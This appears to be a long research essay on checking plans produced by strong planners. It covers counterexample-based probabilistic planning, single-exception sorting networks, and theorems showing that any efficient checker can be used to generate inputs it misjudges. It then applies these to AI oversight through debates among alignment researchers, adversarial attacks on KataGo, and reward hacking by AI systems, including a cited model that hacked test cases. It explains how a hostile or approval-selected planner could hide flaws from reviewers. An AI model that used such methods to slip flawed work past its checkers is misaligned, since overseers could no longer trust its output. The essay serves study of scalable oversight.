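*A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Gretton, 2024) combines d-DNNF counting with the search for counterexamples. In its example, a robot without sensors must reach the centre of a 3×3 grid with probability at least 0.75. The robot's starting column and row are independent, and each is 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 respectively. If the robot hits the outer wall, it stays where it is. It can move left or right only in row 1, the top row, and attempting to do so elsewhere counts as a failure.

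The plan is "up, left, right, down". Moving up takes the robot to the top row from rows 1 and 2, but a robot that began in row 3 only reaches row 2, where it can't move left. For a robot that does reach the top row, the result depends on its starting column:

| Starting column | After "left" | After "right" | In column 2 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | no |

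The last move takes the robot down to row 2. The plan therefore works if the robot starts in one of the first two columns and one of the first two rows, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Swapping "left" and "right" would make the plan fail from column 1 instead of column 3, and the probability would drop to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is too low. Simulation could show with 99% confidence whether each plan's probability is high enough, in about 740 runs for the first plan and 2,900 for the second.

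The planner, P-CPCES, tries the 0.72 plan first. To reject it, P-CPCES needs a set of failing states with a total probability above 0.25, rather than a single counterexample, because an acceptable plan may fail from some states. It groups the failing states as "column 1" and "row 3" and uses a d-DNNF circuit to calculate their combined probability, which is 0.28 rather than 0.3 because the groups share a corner. The next plan must work for at least one of the two groups, and P-CPCES finds the 0.81 plan. That plan fails only from column 3 and row 3, with a combined probability of 0.19, so P-CPCES accepts it.

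The original CPCES would require its next plan to work from every counterexample it had found. If a wall cut off row 3, no plan could work from there, so a single counterexample in that row would end the search even though a plan with a 0.9 chance of success might exist.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of P-CPCES, each with two classical planners, on modified benchmark problems with a limit of 30 minutes. At a threshold of 0.5 they used only one of the classical planners, because the other had timed out on nearly every problem. Their published tables cover 25 problems:

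| Threshold | Solved by at least one version | Best time on dispose p-4-1 | Best time on UTS p9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24 | 1.9 s | 3.3 s |
| 0.90 | 18 | 26 s | 68 s |
| 0.75 | 13 | 214 s | 162 s |
| 0.50 | 14 | 42 s | 107 s |

These times include the search for a plan as well as the checks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown at lower thresholds to the search, because the classical planner has to choose among more alternative groups of states to cover. Near a threshold of 1, the problem resembles ordinary conformant planning, and one failing group often suffices to reject a plan.

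The older planner Probabilistic-FF uses weighted model counting to calculate how likely a plan is to reach the goal, and POND, also older, estimates its progress from random samples. Zhang and colleagues could not get either program to run on their computers, but in published results both have the opposite weakness, running fastest at low thresholds and slowing down sharply near 1. The complexity class is the same at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, so it could not have predicted either pattern.

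### When every requirement involves few facts

*MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) shows that one version of the threshold question is easy even in the worst case. If every clause of a formula in conjunctive normal form has at most three literals, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula. The same is true for any fixed clause length and any fixed fraction. Several papers on planning and probabilistic inference had claimed that the three-literal problem was intractable.

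The proof is simplest for clauses of two literals. A random assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 3/4. If three clauses share no variables, it satisfies all three with probability (3/4)³, or about 0.42, which is below one half, so the answer is "no". If the algorithm can't find three such clauses, the ones it has found contain at most four variables, and every other clause contains at least one of those four. Fixing these variables in each of the 16 possible ways leaves only clauses with a single literal, whose satisfying assignments are easy to count. With three literals per clause, the same step leaves clauses of two literals, whose satisfying assignments are hard to count, so Akmal and Williams look for large groups of clauses that share a common part.

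The theorem applies to some plans, although this application is derived here and does not appear in the paper. Suppose all actions have definite effects, each goal and precondition depends on at most k unknown facts, and these facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false. The plan then succeeds if a list of conditions holds, each involving at most k facts. For a fixed k, the algorithm can decide in linear time whether the plan's chance of success meets a fixed threshold, even though computing that chance exactly can be #P-hard.

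Most plans don't fit these assumptions, and small departures from them can make the problem hard again. Adding one clause of unlimited length to a formula with four literals per clause makes the majority question PP-complete again. A plan with many small requirements could gain such a clause if it also required at least one of a ship's radios to work. The four-literal problem becomes NP-complete if the question is whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, instead of at least half.

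Rewriting a long formula with short clauses doesn't help either. A standard method keeps the number of satisfying assignments the same but adds variables. If a formula involving 60 facts gains 1,000 variables, the threshold of one half becomes 2⁵⁹ out of 2¹⁰⁶⁰ assignments. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a fraction that stays fixed as the formula grows.

Equal odds are also unrealistic for most equipment. If three parts were each as likely to be broken as working, a plan that needed at least one of them would fail one time in eight, so it could not meet a success threshold of 0.9. A modeller can represent a part that breaks once in 1,024 uses as ten coin flips, where the part breaks only if all ten come up heads. But a requirement that involves three such parts then involves 30 flips, and the linear running time includes a factor that depends on the number of flips.

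## Can a planner generate plans that a given checker gets wrong?

Random runs estimate any plan's success rate to within a known margin, so a planner gains almost nothing by searching for plans that a simulation misjudges. But if a plan must work every time and fails from only one starting state in billions, random runs are unlikely to find the failure. The reviewer then needs a checker that searches for counterexamples, and a planner might look for flawed plans whose counterexamples the checker misses. In the DNF translation, the difficulty is in the model, which most reviewers know before they receive a plan. A sorting network, however, is a plan that can be hard to check even though its model is simple and fixed.

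### When the difficulty is in the plan

A sorting network is a fixed list of operations that sorts any list of n values. Each operation, called a comparator, compares the values at two positions and puts the smaller one in the earlier position. Because the sequence of comparators never depends on the values, sorting networks are easy to build into chips and run fast on graphics processors. For the same reason, a sorting network is a conformant plan, in which the unknown starting state is the input list, the actions are the comparators, and the goal is a sorted list.

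A checker needs to test a sorting network only on lists of 0s and 1s. Suppose the network leaves a larger value ahead of a smaller one. We can replace every value at least as large as the larger one with 1 and every other value with 0. Each comparator moves the new values just as it moved the old ones, so the network also fails on the new list. With 16 inputs, this zero-one principle reduces the number of cases from about 21 trillion orderings to 65,536.

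The model has one fact xᵢ for each position, which is true if that position holds a 1. A comparator on positions i and j, with i before j, has two rules that apply when xᵢ is true and xⱼ is false: one makes xᵢ false and the other makes xⱼ true. For 16 inputs there are 120 possible comparators and therefore only 240 rules. Every 16-input network uses the same rules, so nobody can hide a difficult formula in them.

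Checking is nevertheless coNP-complete as the number of inputs grows. Parberry, in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, credits Chung and Ravikumar with the first proof and extends it to networks with few layers, where a layer is a set of comparators that can operate at the same time. He starts from a formula with n variables and n clauses. Each clause contains three variables, exactly one of which must be true, and each variable appears three times. He turns it into a network with 5n inputs:

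1. **Variables.** Each variable gets five inputs, which should be all 0 or all 1. A few comparators process these inputs so that any disagreement shows up in the first and last outputs. The middle three outputs go to the three clauses that contain the variable.
2. **Clauses.** Each clause sorts its three values. The result is 001 only if exactly one of them was 1.
3. **Final sorting.** The rest of the network sorts every list except those in which all the variables are consistent and all the clauses hold.

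The network fails only on lists that represent a solution to the formula, so it is a valid sorting network if and only if the formula has no solution.

Parberry wanted his result to cover networks that engineers might build, and engineers prefer networks with few layers because they take less time. He proves that checking remains hard for networks with at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 layers more than necessary, where n is now the number of inputs. That excess is small for very large n, but for 28 inputs it allows 27 extra layers, and *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) shows that 13 layers in total are enough to sort 28 inputs. Parberry conjectured that checking is hard even for networks with the fewest possible layers.

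### One failure in 65,536 cases

Chung and Ravikumar's proof relied on networks that sort every list of 0s and 1s except one. Parberry gives a simpler construction. For four inputs, it produces a network of five comparators that fails only on 1100:

| Positions compared | List 1100 | List 1101 | List 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1100 | 1101 | 0110 |
| 2 and 3 | 1010 | 1011 | 0110 |
| 3 and 4 | 1001 | 1011 | 0101 |
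| 2 and 3 | 1001 | 1011 | 0011 |
| 1 and 2 | 0101 | 0111 | 0011 |

The first comparator puts the smaller of the first two values in position 1. If that value is 0, the next three comparators sort the other positions, and the whole list is then sorted. If it is 1, the list began with two 1s, and the last comparator can move the 1 in position 1 only one place to the right. The list still ends up sorted unless the other two values were both 0.

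The same design can be used for 16 inputs, where the only list of 0s and 1s it fails to sort is eight 1s followed by eight 0s. The network uses 7 comparators to find the smallest of the first eight values, 56 to sort the other 15 positions and 7 to move the first value into place. Adding one more comparator, on positions 8 and 9, would make the network correct. A reviewer would have to notice that this comparator is missing from a list of 70.

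Random testing would probably miss the flaw. A thousand random lists of 0s and 1s have about a 1.5% chance of including the exception, and a 95% chance requires about 196,000 lists, three times the number of possible lists. Random lists of different numbers test this network better, because it fails whenever the eight largest numbers come first, on average once in 12,870 lists. A thousand of these would still miss the flaw more than 92% of the time.

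Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't help if the planner has access to them. For every unsorted list of 0s and 1s, some network fails only on that list, and Parberry's method constructs it efficiently from an ordinary sorting network. A reviewer who omits even one of the 65,519 unsorted lists of length 16 can therefore receive a flawed network that passes every test. The only basis for this domain is the full set of unsorted lists, whereas two opposite corners were enough for the robot on the empty grid.

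Flawed networks can also be shorter than correct ones. *SAT encodings for sorting networks, single-exception sorting networks and ε-halvers* (Fonollosa, 2018) uses a SAT solver to look for the smallest networks that fail to sort exactly one list. For five, seven and nine inputs, these have one comparator fewer than the smallest correct networks (8 instead of 9, 15 instead of 16, and 24 instead of 25). So a planner that looks for the shortest network that passes a set of tests could arrive at a flawed one if the tests omit the list it fails to sort.

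### How large a network can a reviewer check?

None of this matters for small networks if the reviewer tries every case. Comparing two bits takes one AND and one OR operation, and a processor can do this for 64 lists at once, so checking a billion lists per second is realistic.

| Inputs | Lists of 0s and 1s | Time at a billion lists per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | under 0.1 milliseconds |
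| 28 | 268 million | 0.3 seconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |

Exhaustive checking can therefore determine whether a network is correct for up to about 40 inputs, or 50 if the reviewer has several processors and is willing to wait. This covers the standard list of the best known small networks, which stops at 32 inputs.

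SAT solvers can check larger sorting networks than brute force can, but how much larger depends on the network. jix.one's *Proving 50-Year-Old Sorting Networks Optimal* (2021), a blog post by a researcher who proved that the best known networks for 11 and 12 inputs are as small as possible, acknowledges that checking is coNP-complete but reports that, in its author's experience, a SAT solver checks most of the larger networks that come up in a search for good ones much faster than brute force does. Solvers can also help find networks, which is harder. For the 28-input network with 13 layers, a program on a small desktop computer chose the first six layers, and a SAT solver then filled in the other seven in about half a minute.

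The networks in Parberry's proof are much larger. A formula with 300 variables, which is big enough to be hard for a good solver, becomes a network with 1,500 inputs. Engineers who need a network of that size normally use a general method proven correct for every size, such as Batcher's merge sort. An irregular 1,500-input network from an untrusted planner would have no such proof, so the reviewer would have to rely on the solver.

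### Using a checker to find its own mistakes

If P ≠ NP, every efficient sorting-network checker gets some networks wrong. The proof that checking sorting networks is coNP-complete doesn't show how a planner could find those networks. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case…*, prove that a planner can use the checker itself to find them.

Their theorem states that if NP is not contained in BPP, then for every efficient SAT algorithm there is a samplable distribution of formulas on which the algorithm often errs. BPP is the class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of error, and the assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. A distribution is samplable if an efficient randomised program can generate formulas from it.

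The proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm S that either returns a satisfying assignment or reports that it found none. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, presents this version. If S is deterministic, the generator works as follows:

1. **State the failure.** Choose a length n and consider the claim "there is a formula ψ of length n, with a satisfying assignment a, for which S finds no assignment".
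2. **Write the claim as a formula.** S runs in polynomial time, so a formula φ of polynomial length can describe every step of its computation. The variables of φ spell out ψ, a and the run of S on ψ.
3. **Give φ to S.** If S finds no assignment, S has failed on φ, which is satisfiable whenever the claim is true. If S does find an assignment, that assignment spells out a formula ψ on which S fails.

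Either way, the generator gets a satisfiable formula that S can't solve. The claim must be true for infinitely many lengths n, because otherwise S would fail on only finitely many formulas. Hard-coding the answers to those would give an efficient algorithm for SAT, contradicting P ≠ NP.

Finding an error is harder when the algorithm answers only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", because it can err in both directions. The generator uses the algorithm's answers to search for a satisfying assignment, fixing one variable at a time. Suppose the algorithm labels a formula satisfiable, but labels it unsatisfiable both with x set to true and with x set to false. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, but the generator may be unable to tell which, so it picks one of the three formulas at random.

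Gutfreund and colleagues also require the generator to produce formulas of exactly the requested length. This can require combining the results of two searches, which gives up to six candidate formulas, so their guaranteed error rate for deterministic algorithms is 1/6. They point out that if six fixed procedures each always output the formula at a different position on the list, one of them must produce an error every time for infinitely many lengths. The proof doesn't identify which one.

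For randomised algorithms, they prove an error rate of just over 3% and say they did not try to optimise it. Vereshchagin calculates that their method can reach almost 1/6 if the generator may vary the length of its formulas, and he raises this to almost 1/3. His generator first runs the algorithm many times on each of the three formulas. If the more common answer for one formula comes up less than two-thirds of the time, the generator outputs that formula, because the algorithm will get it wrong about a third of the time or more whichever answer is correct. Otherwise it chooses among the three at random, favouring formulas on which the answers were less consistent.

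| What the algorithm does | Error rate on the generator's formulas |
|---|---|
| Answers yes or no, without randomness | at least 1/6 |
| Answers yes or no, with randomness (Gutfreund and colleagues) | just over 3% |
| Answers yes or no, with randomness (Vereshchagin) | almost 1/3 |
| Must return an assignment | close to 100% |

An algorithm that guesses at random is wrong half the time, so one half is the highest error rate anyone could hope to prove for yes-or-no answers. Vereshchagin left open whether the rate can exceed 1/3. The last row, which also covers randomised algorithms, comes from later work by Gutfreund that Vereshchagin cites.

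### From missed assignments to flawed plans

The last row matters most for plan checking. A checker that must produce a counterexample state can't reject a good plan, because one simulation would expose the error. It can still miss a counterexample, though. In the SAT check, missing a satisfying assignment means missing a flaw in the plan. A reviewer who accepts every plan the checker can't refute would accept nearly all the flawed plans from such a generator.

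The theorem covers only checkers with a polynomial time limit. CPCES's checker is always right if it has unlimited time, but the theorem applies if a reviewer stops it after a fixed time and treats "no counterexample yet" as a pass.

If the planner may write the model, the DNF translation turns each of the generator's formulas into a one-step plan. Combining the theorem with Parberry's proof gives a stronger conclusion, derived here, in which the planner does not have to change any of the model's rules. Any efficient checker for sorting networks can be used as a SAT algorithm by converting a formula into a network, running the checker on the network, and converting any unsorted list it finds back into an assignment. The theorem provides formulas on which this algorithm fails, and the corresponding networks are flawed but pass the check.

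This argument depends on being able to write arbitrary formulas as plans. Sorting networks allow this, but many domains don't. In a model of bounded width, for example, a small basis is enough to detect every flawed plan, so no efficient translation can turn hard formulas into plans for that model unless P = NP. Most real models fall somewhere between these cases, and a reviewer would need to study each one to find out whether its plans can encode hard formulas.

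### What the generator needs

The generator in the proof has to run the checker on a formula describing the checker's own computation, so it needs much more time than an ordinary check. Suppose a checker takes n² steps on a formula of length n. For n = 1,000, that is a million steps, and the formula describing them has length at least a million. Running the checker on this formula takes at least 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. If the checker takes n³ steps, the same calculation gives 10²⁷ steps, or about 30 billion years. The proof shows that a generator exists, but running it is hardly a practical way to produce flawed plans.

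A planner may well have more computing time than its reviewer. Pavan, Santhanam and Vinodchandran (2006) explain in *Some Results on Average-Case Hardness Within the Polynomial Hierarchy* that the proof relies on this advantage. They also show that extending the theorem to generators with less time than the checker would imply that some problems in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, have no polynomial-size circuits. That would be a major breakthrough in complexity theory, so they consider such an extension unlikely with the techniques available.

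The generator also needs the checker's program, because it encodes the program's steps in a formula. A reviewer could try to keep the program secret, but many reviewers use public SAT solvers. The theorem still applies if a reviewer uses two checkers and rejects any plan that either one refutes, because the pair is itself an efficient checker with its own hard plans. The pair might still catch plans designed to defeat only one of the two.

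Gutfreund and colleagues prove a weaker result for a planner that has no information about the checker. A single distribution of formulas is hard for every efficient algorithm, but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time. The guaranteed error rate is also lower and may shrink slowly as the formulas get longer.

The size of the flawed plan depends on whether the checker solves the long formula φ. If the checker fails, the plan may have millions of parts, and a reviewer could reject it for its size alone. But if the checker solves φ, the planner gets the short formula ψ. A better checker can thus help the planner find a smaller plan that the same checker gets wrong.

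The theorem guarantees such formulas at infinitely many lengths, but these might be very far apart and need not include any length that a reviewer will see. Vereshchagin shows that the generator works at every length under the stronger assumption that the lengths at which each algorithm fails are never too far apart.

### Hard on average

Average-case complexity, which Leonid Levin founded in 1986, studies how hard problems are on instances drawn from a distribution rather than in the worst case. The difficulty can depend heavily on the distribution. *Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* (Goldenberg and Karthik C.S., 2019) gives the example of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no two connected points match. The problem is NP-hard, yet an algorithm can solve it in linear time on almost all random graphs.

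If NP is not contained in BPP, the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues implies that no efficient checker for SAT does well on every source of instances that an efficient program can generate. But it allows each source to have some checker that does well on it. For plans, the outcome may then depend on who chooses last, since a planner that knows the checker can look for plans it gets wrong, and a reviewer who knows the source of the plans can look for a checker that suits it.

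In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to these questions. *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness* (Hubáček, Naor and Yogev, 2016) gives short definitions of them. The last column of the table below translates them into plan checking, assuming a domain flexible enough to express arbitrary formulas as plans.

| World | What is true there | What a planner could do |
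|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy even in the worst case | nothing, since an efficient checker handles every plan |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | defeat a given checker, although another checker would handle most of the same plans |
| Pessiland | some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | use one source of plans that often defeats every efficient checker, but without a reliable way to know the flaws itself |
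| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | quickly produce flawed plans that defeat every efficient checker, and know the flaw in each |
| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography exists | the same as in Minicrypt |

Gutfreund and colleagues consider a sixth world between the first two, which they call Super-Heuristica, and prove that it doesn't exist. NP problems would be hard in the worst case there, but a single algorithm would do well on every samplable distribution, so a reviewer could safely ignore the worst case.

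Nobody knows which of the five worlds is ours. Ruling out Heuristica would require proving that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average for a fixed samplable distribution. Gutfreund and colleagues call this an open question and cite results showing that several natural kinds of proof can't succeed unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most theorists think unlikely.

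Researchers have had more success turning occasional hardness into frequent hardness. Goldenberg and Karthik C.S. study MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many of a formula's clauses as possible. They assume that every efficient algorithm fails on at least a small fraction of the formulas from some distribution, and that this fraction shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the formula's length. They then join many formulas into one, so that solving the large formula means solving all the small ones. Every efficient algorithm fails on at least 99% of formulas from the resulting distribution.

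Large projects can have a similar effect even when the planner has no ill intent. If a plan has 500 independent parts and each has a 1% chance of being too hard for the checker, the chance that the checker can handle them all is less than 1%. This mainly makes it harder to prove that a good plan works. It doesn't help a planner hide a flaw, because a counterexample in any one part refutes the whole plan.

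### What one-way functions would add

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, since no efficient method is known for recovering the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But most modern cryptography depends on them, so anyone who relies on encryption is in effect assuming that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, the worlds where one-way functions exist.

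One-way functions would remove the main practical obstacles to generating flawed plans. The generator of Gutfreund and colleagues starts with a checker and works towards a plan that defeats it. With a one-way function, a planner could instead start by choosing a secret starting state, then build a plan that fails only from that state and any others the function maps to the same output. The planner would need less computing time than the checker and would not have to know which checker the reviewer uses. It would also know a state from which the plan fails, which might be useful for causing the failure later.

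Vereshchagin notes that if someone could efficiently generate satisfiable formulas together with satisfying assignments that no efficient algorithm could find, the generator would itself provide a one-way function, at least for infinitely many lengths. So if one-way functions don't exist even in this weaker sense, a planner can't efficiently produce flaws that it knows about but every efficient checker misses.

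Such a plan is possible only if the reviewer's domain can represent the computation of a candidate one-way function, which takes many steps that thoroughly mix the unknown facts. Sorting networks with enough inputs can represent this computation, and so can models with general "if–then" rules. A plan for delivering 50 packages whose starting locations don't affect one another can't, because each goal depends on only one package.

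## Would a strong planner seek out plans that checkers get wrong?

A planner that could find flawed plans its checker misses might have no reason to look for them. That depends on how the planner settles on the plan it submits:

- An **indifferent** planner makes its plan without regard to the checker, like an engineer who designs a delivery route before learning how anyone will assess it.
- An **approval-selected** planner submits whatever the checker rates highly, or has learned from past ratings what scores well. It need not know that the checker makes mistakes.
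- A **hostile** planner wants the reviewer to accept a plan it knows to be flawed.

A checker's usual error rate is a fair guide to how often it will misjudge an indifferent planner's plans. A hostile planner has a motive to use the checker to find the checker's mistakes, as the generator of Gutfreund and colleagues does. Approval-selected planners matter most for AI, because developers commonly train AI systems by rewarding outputs that a checker scores highly.

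### How selection finds errors without intent

Suppose a program submits random plans until one passes. One plan in 1,000 is good, and the checker accepts every good plan and one in every 10,000 flawed plans. About 9% of the plans that pass are then flawed. On a harder task, where only one plan in a million is good, 99% of the plans that pass are flawed, even though the checker's error rate is the same. If the task is impossible, every plan that passes is flawed.

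When the checker gives scores, the average error in the winning plan's score also depends on how many plans the planner chooses from. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus the checker's error. True values average 50 and errors average 0, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the planner submits the top-scoring plan out of N, the winner's average error is (10/√2) × m(N), where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

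In the last column of the table, the checker has a blind spot. One plan in 10,000 is worthless, but the checker gives it a score of 200.

| Plans searched | Winner's true value | Checker's error on the winner | Chance that a worthless plan wins, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 61 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 68 | 18 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 73 | 23 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 77 | 27 | 63% |
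| 1,000,000 | 84 | 34 | almost 100% |

The longer a planner searches, the more the checker overrates the top-scoring plan, because a plan needs a scoring error in its favor as well as high true value to come first among many. If the checker has no blind spot, the top plan's true value also rises, so a longer search still helps, but with a blind spot, a long search almost guarantees a worthless plan.

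The planner in this example never considers how the checker works. The same overestimate occurs when the plans come from many planners. If 1,000 honest contractors each submit one plan and the reviewer picks the one with the highest score, that score is still about 23 points too high on average.

A comment on the forum post *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* applies this argument to research by AI systems, saying that rewarding work that looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer. A reply says it is very unclear how big this problem is. The table suggests that its size depends on the checker's rare, large errors, and few people know how common those are, which might explain the disagreement. Random simulation is an exception, because its errors are small and predictable.

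### Is checking easier than planning?

Checking a solution can be harder than finding one for problems outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, anyone can write a computer program that halts, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Many people still expect reviewers to keep up with strong planners because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), thinks this expectation comes from a biased set of examples, since people who cite P ≠ NP have in mind problems in NP.

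Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and get one 6.000001 inches high, you can ask for a taller one. Likewise, you can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring if the planner is looking for cases that fool the reviewer, because the reviewer then sees nothing to send back.

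Christiano also objected that flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out. It is hard to find a security hole in a large program but usually easy to verify a correct report of one, so reviewers can have other AI systems search for flaws. He asked for examples of security holes that are hard to confirm even with an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano thought people could still look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten hours to confirm.

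For conformant plans, Christiano's second point always holds, because the reviewer can confirm a counterexample state with one simulation. But if the assistants report no flaw, the reviewer doesn't know whether the plan is sound or the assistants missed something. A commenter on Wentworth's argument similarly said that checking a plan for a hidden dangerous message is more like a coNP problem than an NP problem.

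In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question. He writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way. Christiano, by contrast, thinks it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. He accepts that someone could design a chip that only looks useful, but expects this to be harder than designing a useful one.

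A comment below Wentworth's post points out that Wentworth and Christiano are partly defending different claims. Wentworth compares making something simple with checking anything that anyone might submit, whereas Christiano compares making and checking things of the same complexity. Both can be right. A plan that took a month to make and would take a week to check supports Christiano's claim, but a reviewer with only one day still couldn't finish checking it.

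In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) takes a view close to Christiano's, that checking work is usually easier than doing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a phone they couldn't build. He makes an exception for cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He proposes training AI assistants to point out possible flaws, which people then confirm.

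Leike acknowledges that the assistants may miss flaws. Confirming a flaw can also require a complicated test, which a second assistant may have to check. An audience member compared the resulting levels of assistance to the polynomial hierarchy. Leike still expects alignment research to be easier to evaluate than to produce. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, however, argues that some kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences.

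Leike also suggested measuring progress by inserting a flaw into a real answer and testing whether reviewers find it more often with an assistant's help. If the inserted flaws are ordinary, the result mainly applies to an indifferent planner, because the flaws that remain in an approval-selected planner's work are the ones that earlier reviewers missed. As a remedy, Leike mentions discarding every inserted flaw that people find unaided and testing only on the rest.

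### Turner's objection to optimising for grades

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, thinks the problem lies in how developers set up the planner. Suppose they want an AI system to make diamonds. They build an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and they train the actor to aim for the highest grade. If the training succeeds, the actor's goal is high grades, not diamonds. The plan with the highest grade may be one that makes the grader wrongly predict an absurdly large number of diamonds.

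Turner compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. Only the first gains anything by deceiving her. Similarly, a system whose goal was to produce diamonds could still evaluate its plans, but it would have reason to avoid plans that fooled its own evaluation, because they would produce no diamonds. Turner therefore concludes that developers should stop building systems whose goal is a high grade, not that alignment is impossible. He adds that rewarding a system during training doesn't necessarily make reward its goal.

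Critics replied that searching for high-scoring plans may be too useful for developers to give up. They also argued that any system that picks the best of several plans runs some of the same risk, and that people come to believe crazy ideologies even when no grader is scoring them. Turner agreed that the risk is real but thought its size matters, because people usually consider about three plans rather than all possible ones. In the bell curve example, the best of three plans has an average error of 6 points, compared with 34 for the best of a million.

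His advice is for whoever builds the planner. A reviewer usually can't tell what a planner's goal is, but can ask how many candidate plans it scored and which checker it used. If the reviewer uses a different checker whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, that checker will, on average, neither overrate nor underrate the winning plan. This protection weakens if the planner can keep resubmitting plans or if the two checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

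### What happened in Go

Experiments with the board game Go show how well a program can do by training to exploit another program's mistakes. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. It judges positions with a neural network and looks ahead by simulating possible moves. Its developers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

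Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an adversary through repeated play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could find out which moves KataGo was likely to make, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. It learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones. KataGo rates such rings as almost indestructible until the adversary is about to capture them. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

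Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun to include ring positions in its training. The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. Finally, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

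| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | no search | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 96% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
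| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The fifth row comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary of its work. Different adversaries achieved these results, so the rows don't measure the effect of search alone. For example, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. But most of the successful new adversaries used variations on the same ring, and the final adversary from the nine rounds needed only 26% as much computing power as the program it beat. Within the nine rounds, however, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

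The Go results also suggest how much protection a second checker gives. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and 2.5% against the vision transformer at 512 visits. Their mistakes were therefore related to KataGo's, but switching programs removed most of the adversary's advantage until it could train against the new program.

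KataGo loses to the ring attack because it learned a faulty way of judging rings. It probably learned this because such positions rarely arose when it played against copies of itself. In 1980 David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved that Go is PSPACE-hard on boards of unlimited size, so no efficient program can judge every position correctly unless P = PSPACE. That result doesn't explain KataGo's losses, since amateurs can easily defend against the ring attack and also beat the adversary that uses it, which otherwise plays badly.

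### AI agents and their graders

Gleave and colleagues draw a parallel with AI training. If an AI system that grades another has similar weaknesses, the system being graded can score higher by exploiting them than by doing its task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In these cases, the program met the literal terms of its reward but not their intent. Leike recalls in his 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* that the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to "hacking test cases", although he has become more optimistic about alignment overall.

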